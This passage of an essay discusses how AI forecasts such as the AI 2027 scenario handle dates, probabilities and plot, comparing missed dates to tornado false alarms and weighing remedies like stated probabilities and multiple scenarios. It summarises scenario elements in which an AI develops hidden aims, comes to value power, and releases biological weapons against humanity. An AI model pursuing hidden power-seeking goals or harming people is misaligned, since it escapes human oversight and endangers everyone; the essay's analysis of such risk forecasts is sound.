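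In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported much less worrying results from surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in people's counties was unrelated to how often they believed warnings were false, and it did not predict whether they took protective action. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deaths, but because the studies disagree, nobody can assume that each false alarm reduces trust by a fixed amount, even for tornadoes.

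The tornado research is partly encouraging for forecasters. The imaginary forecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would be wrong about as often as a tornado warning, and people still find tornado warnings worth having. But sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while stopping advanced AI research for years could mean giving up a great deal. People will reasonably want fewer false alarms before they agree to a pause.

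Residents see dozens of tornado warnings and can learn that a warning means a higher chance of a tornado, whereas a forecast of AGI in 2027 comes only once, and many people take it to mean that AGI will arrive that year. A national weather service issues warnings as a routine duty, but Kokotajlo's group campaigns for an international agreement on AI, and a sceptic may suspect that this affects its dates. Nobody appears to have measured how a missed date affects trust in warnings about AI.

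AI forecasters also hope to prevent what they predict. In its August update, the group said its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that it allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. The new rule is clearer, but it makes the forecast harder to test. If companies pause in 2027, as the group wants, and no superhuman researcher arrives, critics can say that the forecast failed, the group can say that its condition was not met, and neither will be able to prove its case.

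### Rejecting the path

Readers may also reject a scenario because of its plot, whether or not its dates prove right. *AI 2027* has one leading company, a race between the United States and China, a theft by Chinese spies and an AI with hidden aims. Someone who finds any of these unbelievable may dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe too, although a catastrophe could happen without most of them.

The forecasters did not expect every detail of their scenario to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely option for broad matters such as misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. The AI's goals were the hardest to choose. The team decided that the AI would come to value power, resources and other things that help with almost any aim for their own sake. Lifland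 thought they had given this a probability of about 10% or 20%.

Events have already differed from parts of the scenario. Its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", describes China's leaders merging the country's AI projects and focusing on acquiring computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this had not happened by August, as far as the group could tell. The scenario also described OpenBrain as secure against professional cybercriminals by then, but the group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents. The group thought it had been roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind.

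There could still be a dangerous race even though the Chinese effort is missing. In the story, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears China, but fear of a rival American company could have a similar effect. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind, which he had written off, has recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models. If so, the scenario looks less accurate in placing one company far in front, but three companies close together may each have more reason to hurry.

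Opponents can cite a departure from a scenario's path before its date has passed. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels, contrary to the prediction that one would improve itself and leave the others behind. This fairly described the market at the time, but it was weak evidence against *AI 2027*, in which AI does not give one company a decisive advantage until 2027.

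Tadepalli's main objection is also to the path. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research, but the forecast of superintelligence needs another step, from an AI that is excellent at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt that step, because they think an AI would need data from other kinds of work, which more research inside an AI company cannot supply. Even a correct date for the superhuman researcher would not settle this disagreement.

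Wennerberg's post shows how readers could confuse a vivid scenario with a plainer forecast. The November update predicted an AI researcher in 2027 and warned of an "extremely bad position" if it was misaligned. To explain that phrase, Wennerberg quoted the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. The update did not predict those events, but readers who know the story may assume that it did.

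People who believe the story can also be too attached to its path or its date. Vance apparently took the Chinese rivalry from it without the warning about racing. The blogger thezvi told his readers in *Quickly, There's No Time* to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 but not to rely on it. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at a little under 50%, and wrote that a plan is bad if it has no fallback for events taking longer. A campaigner who spends all her money in 2027, or a government that passes a law that expires in 2028, would have no such fallback.

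### The case for sticking to dates and details

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their precision by saying that "sticking our necks out" makes it possible to see years later who was right. This is a strong argument, because a vague warning can never be wrong, and so nobody learns anything when it seems to come true. If they had written only that AI might become dangerous quite soon, nobody could have calculated that events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace or pointed out that China had not woken up.

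A specific scenario also helps the forecasters. Kokotajlo now checks whether events are following roughly the scenario's course, then adjusts the remaining dates for the difference in speed. In August, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028. This method works only if events continue to follow the course the scenario describes.

A dated forecast can be judged fairly only if it comes with a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises this problem with Anthropic's statement that it expected extremely capable AI by then. According to the post, the forecast will probably be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027, but it is hard to tell what probability Anthropic meant, since some of its statements sounded like more than 50%. A forecaster who said 90% should lose far more trust after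 a miss than one who said 20%. Without a stated probability, supporters will remember the forecast as more cautious than critics do.

Even accurate forecasts of dates and revenue are little evidence of what a future AI would want. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. The same distinction limits what critics can conclude from a missed date. If a superhuman coder arrives later than forecast, that is evidence against the forecast speed, but a sceptic needs some other argument against the direction.

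### Reducing the cost of being wrong

*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the scenario's title because the forecasters' medians were later than 2027, so by their own estimates events would refute the warning just before people needed it. If AGI came in 2029, the public would have spent 2028 mocking a scenario called *AI 2027*. One of the team replied that all the authors had modal years of roughly 2027. This answers the charge that the title was dishonest, but not the worry about timing. If the November estimates are right, the title may prove well chosen, but the team could not have known that in 2025.

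The simplest remedy is to leave the year out of the title. The group instead called its later scenario *AI 2040*, because superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments adopt the group's plan. Someone who sees only the two titles could easily think that the group has postponed its prediction by 13 years. A scenario could also date its events from a milestone, such as three or nine months after the first superhuman coder, so that a late coder would not make everything else look wrong. Undated warnings might feel less urgent. Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses suggests that near dates do little to change people's demands, but nobody has tested this for warnings of extinction.

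Writing several scenarios would avoid relying on a single date and path. The two endings of *AI 2027* help little, because they share the same company, race and dates until autumn 2027. A better set might include a story about three evenly matched companies in 2028, one set in 2035 without a Chinese rival, and one in which people gradually lose control through many small failures. A reader who rejected one would still have the others to consider. But a scenario of this quality takes about a year to write, and newspapers would probably report only the most alarming one. Tetlock's experts also became less consistent as they considered more scenarios, so each story would need a stated share of the total risk.

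Printing probabilities is easy and could have prevented some of the confusion. "We think there is about a one in five chance that events will move this fast" would fit under the title of *AI 2027*, and it matches Alexander's description of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. But readers may still overlook the numbers. Wennerberg complained that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had put the chance that AI would seriously disrupt ordinary life or kill people within a year at perhaps 20%, then buried the estimate in dry qualifications. Wennerberg also thought Hubinger's 10% for human extinction sounded like a fun fact. He wrote that protesters who claim on posters that AI will kill everyone at least make themselves clear.

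Groups whose members disagree have an additional problem. One reader of the August update thought the AI Futures Project should settle on a simpler, unified message if it was trying to address the public, but that separate forecasters should feel no pressure to agree. Those aims conflict, because Lifland's doubts are useful information but make the message harder to follow. The group could give a range covering all its members' forecasts and explain the differences further down.

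Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending, without a date or a path, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute them. This also leaves an undecided reader with almost nothing to check along the way. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether a superhuman researcher has arrived, but the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone can be tested directly only when somebody builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their case easier to check by saying in advance what they expect to see in weaker systems and which results would lower their estimate of the risk.
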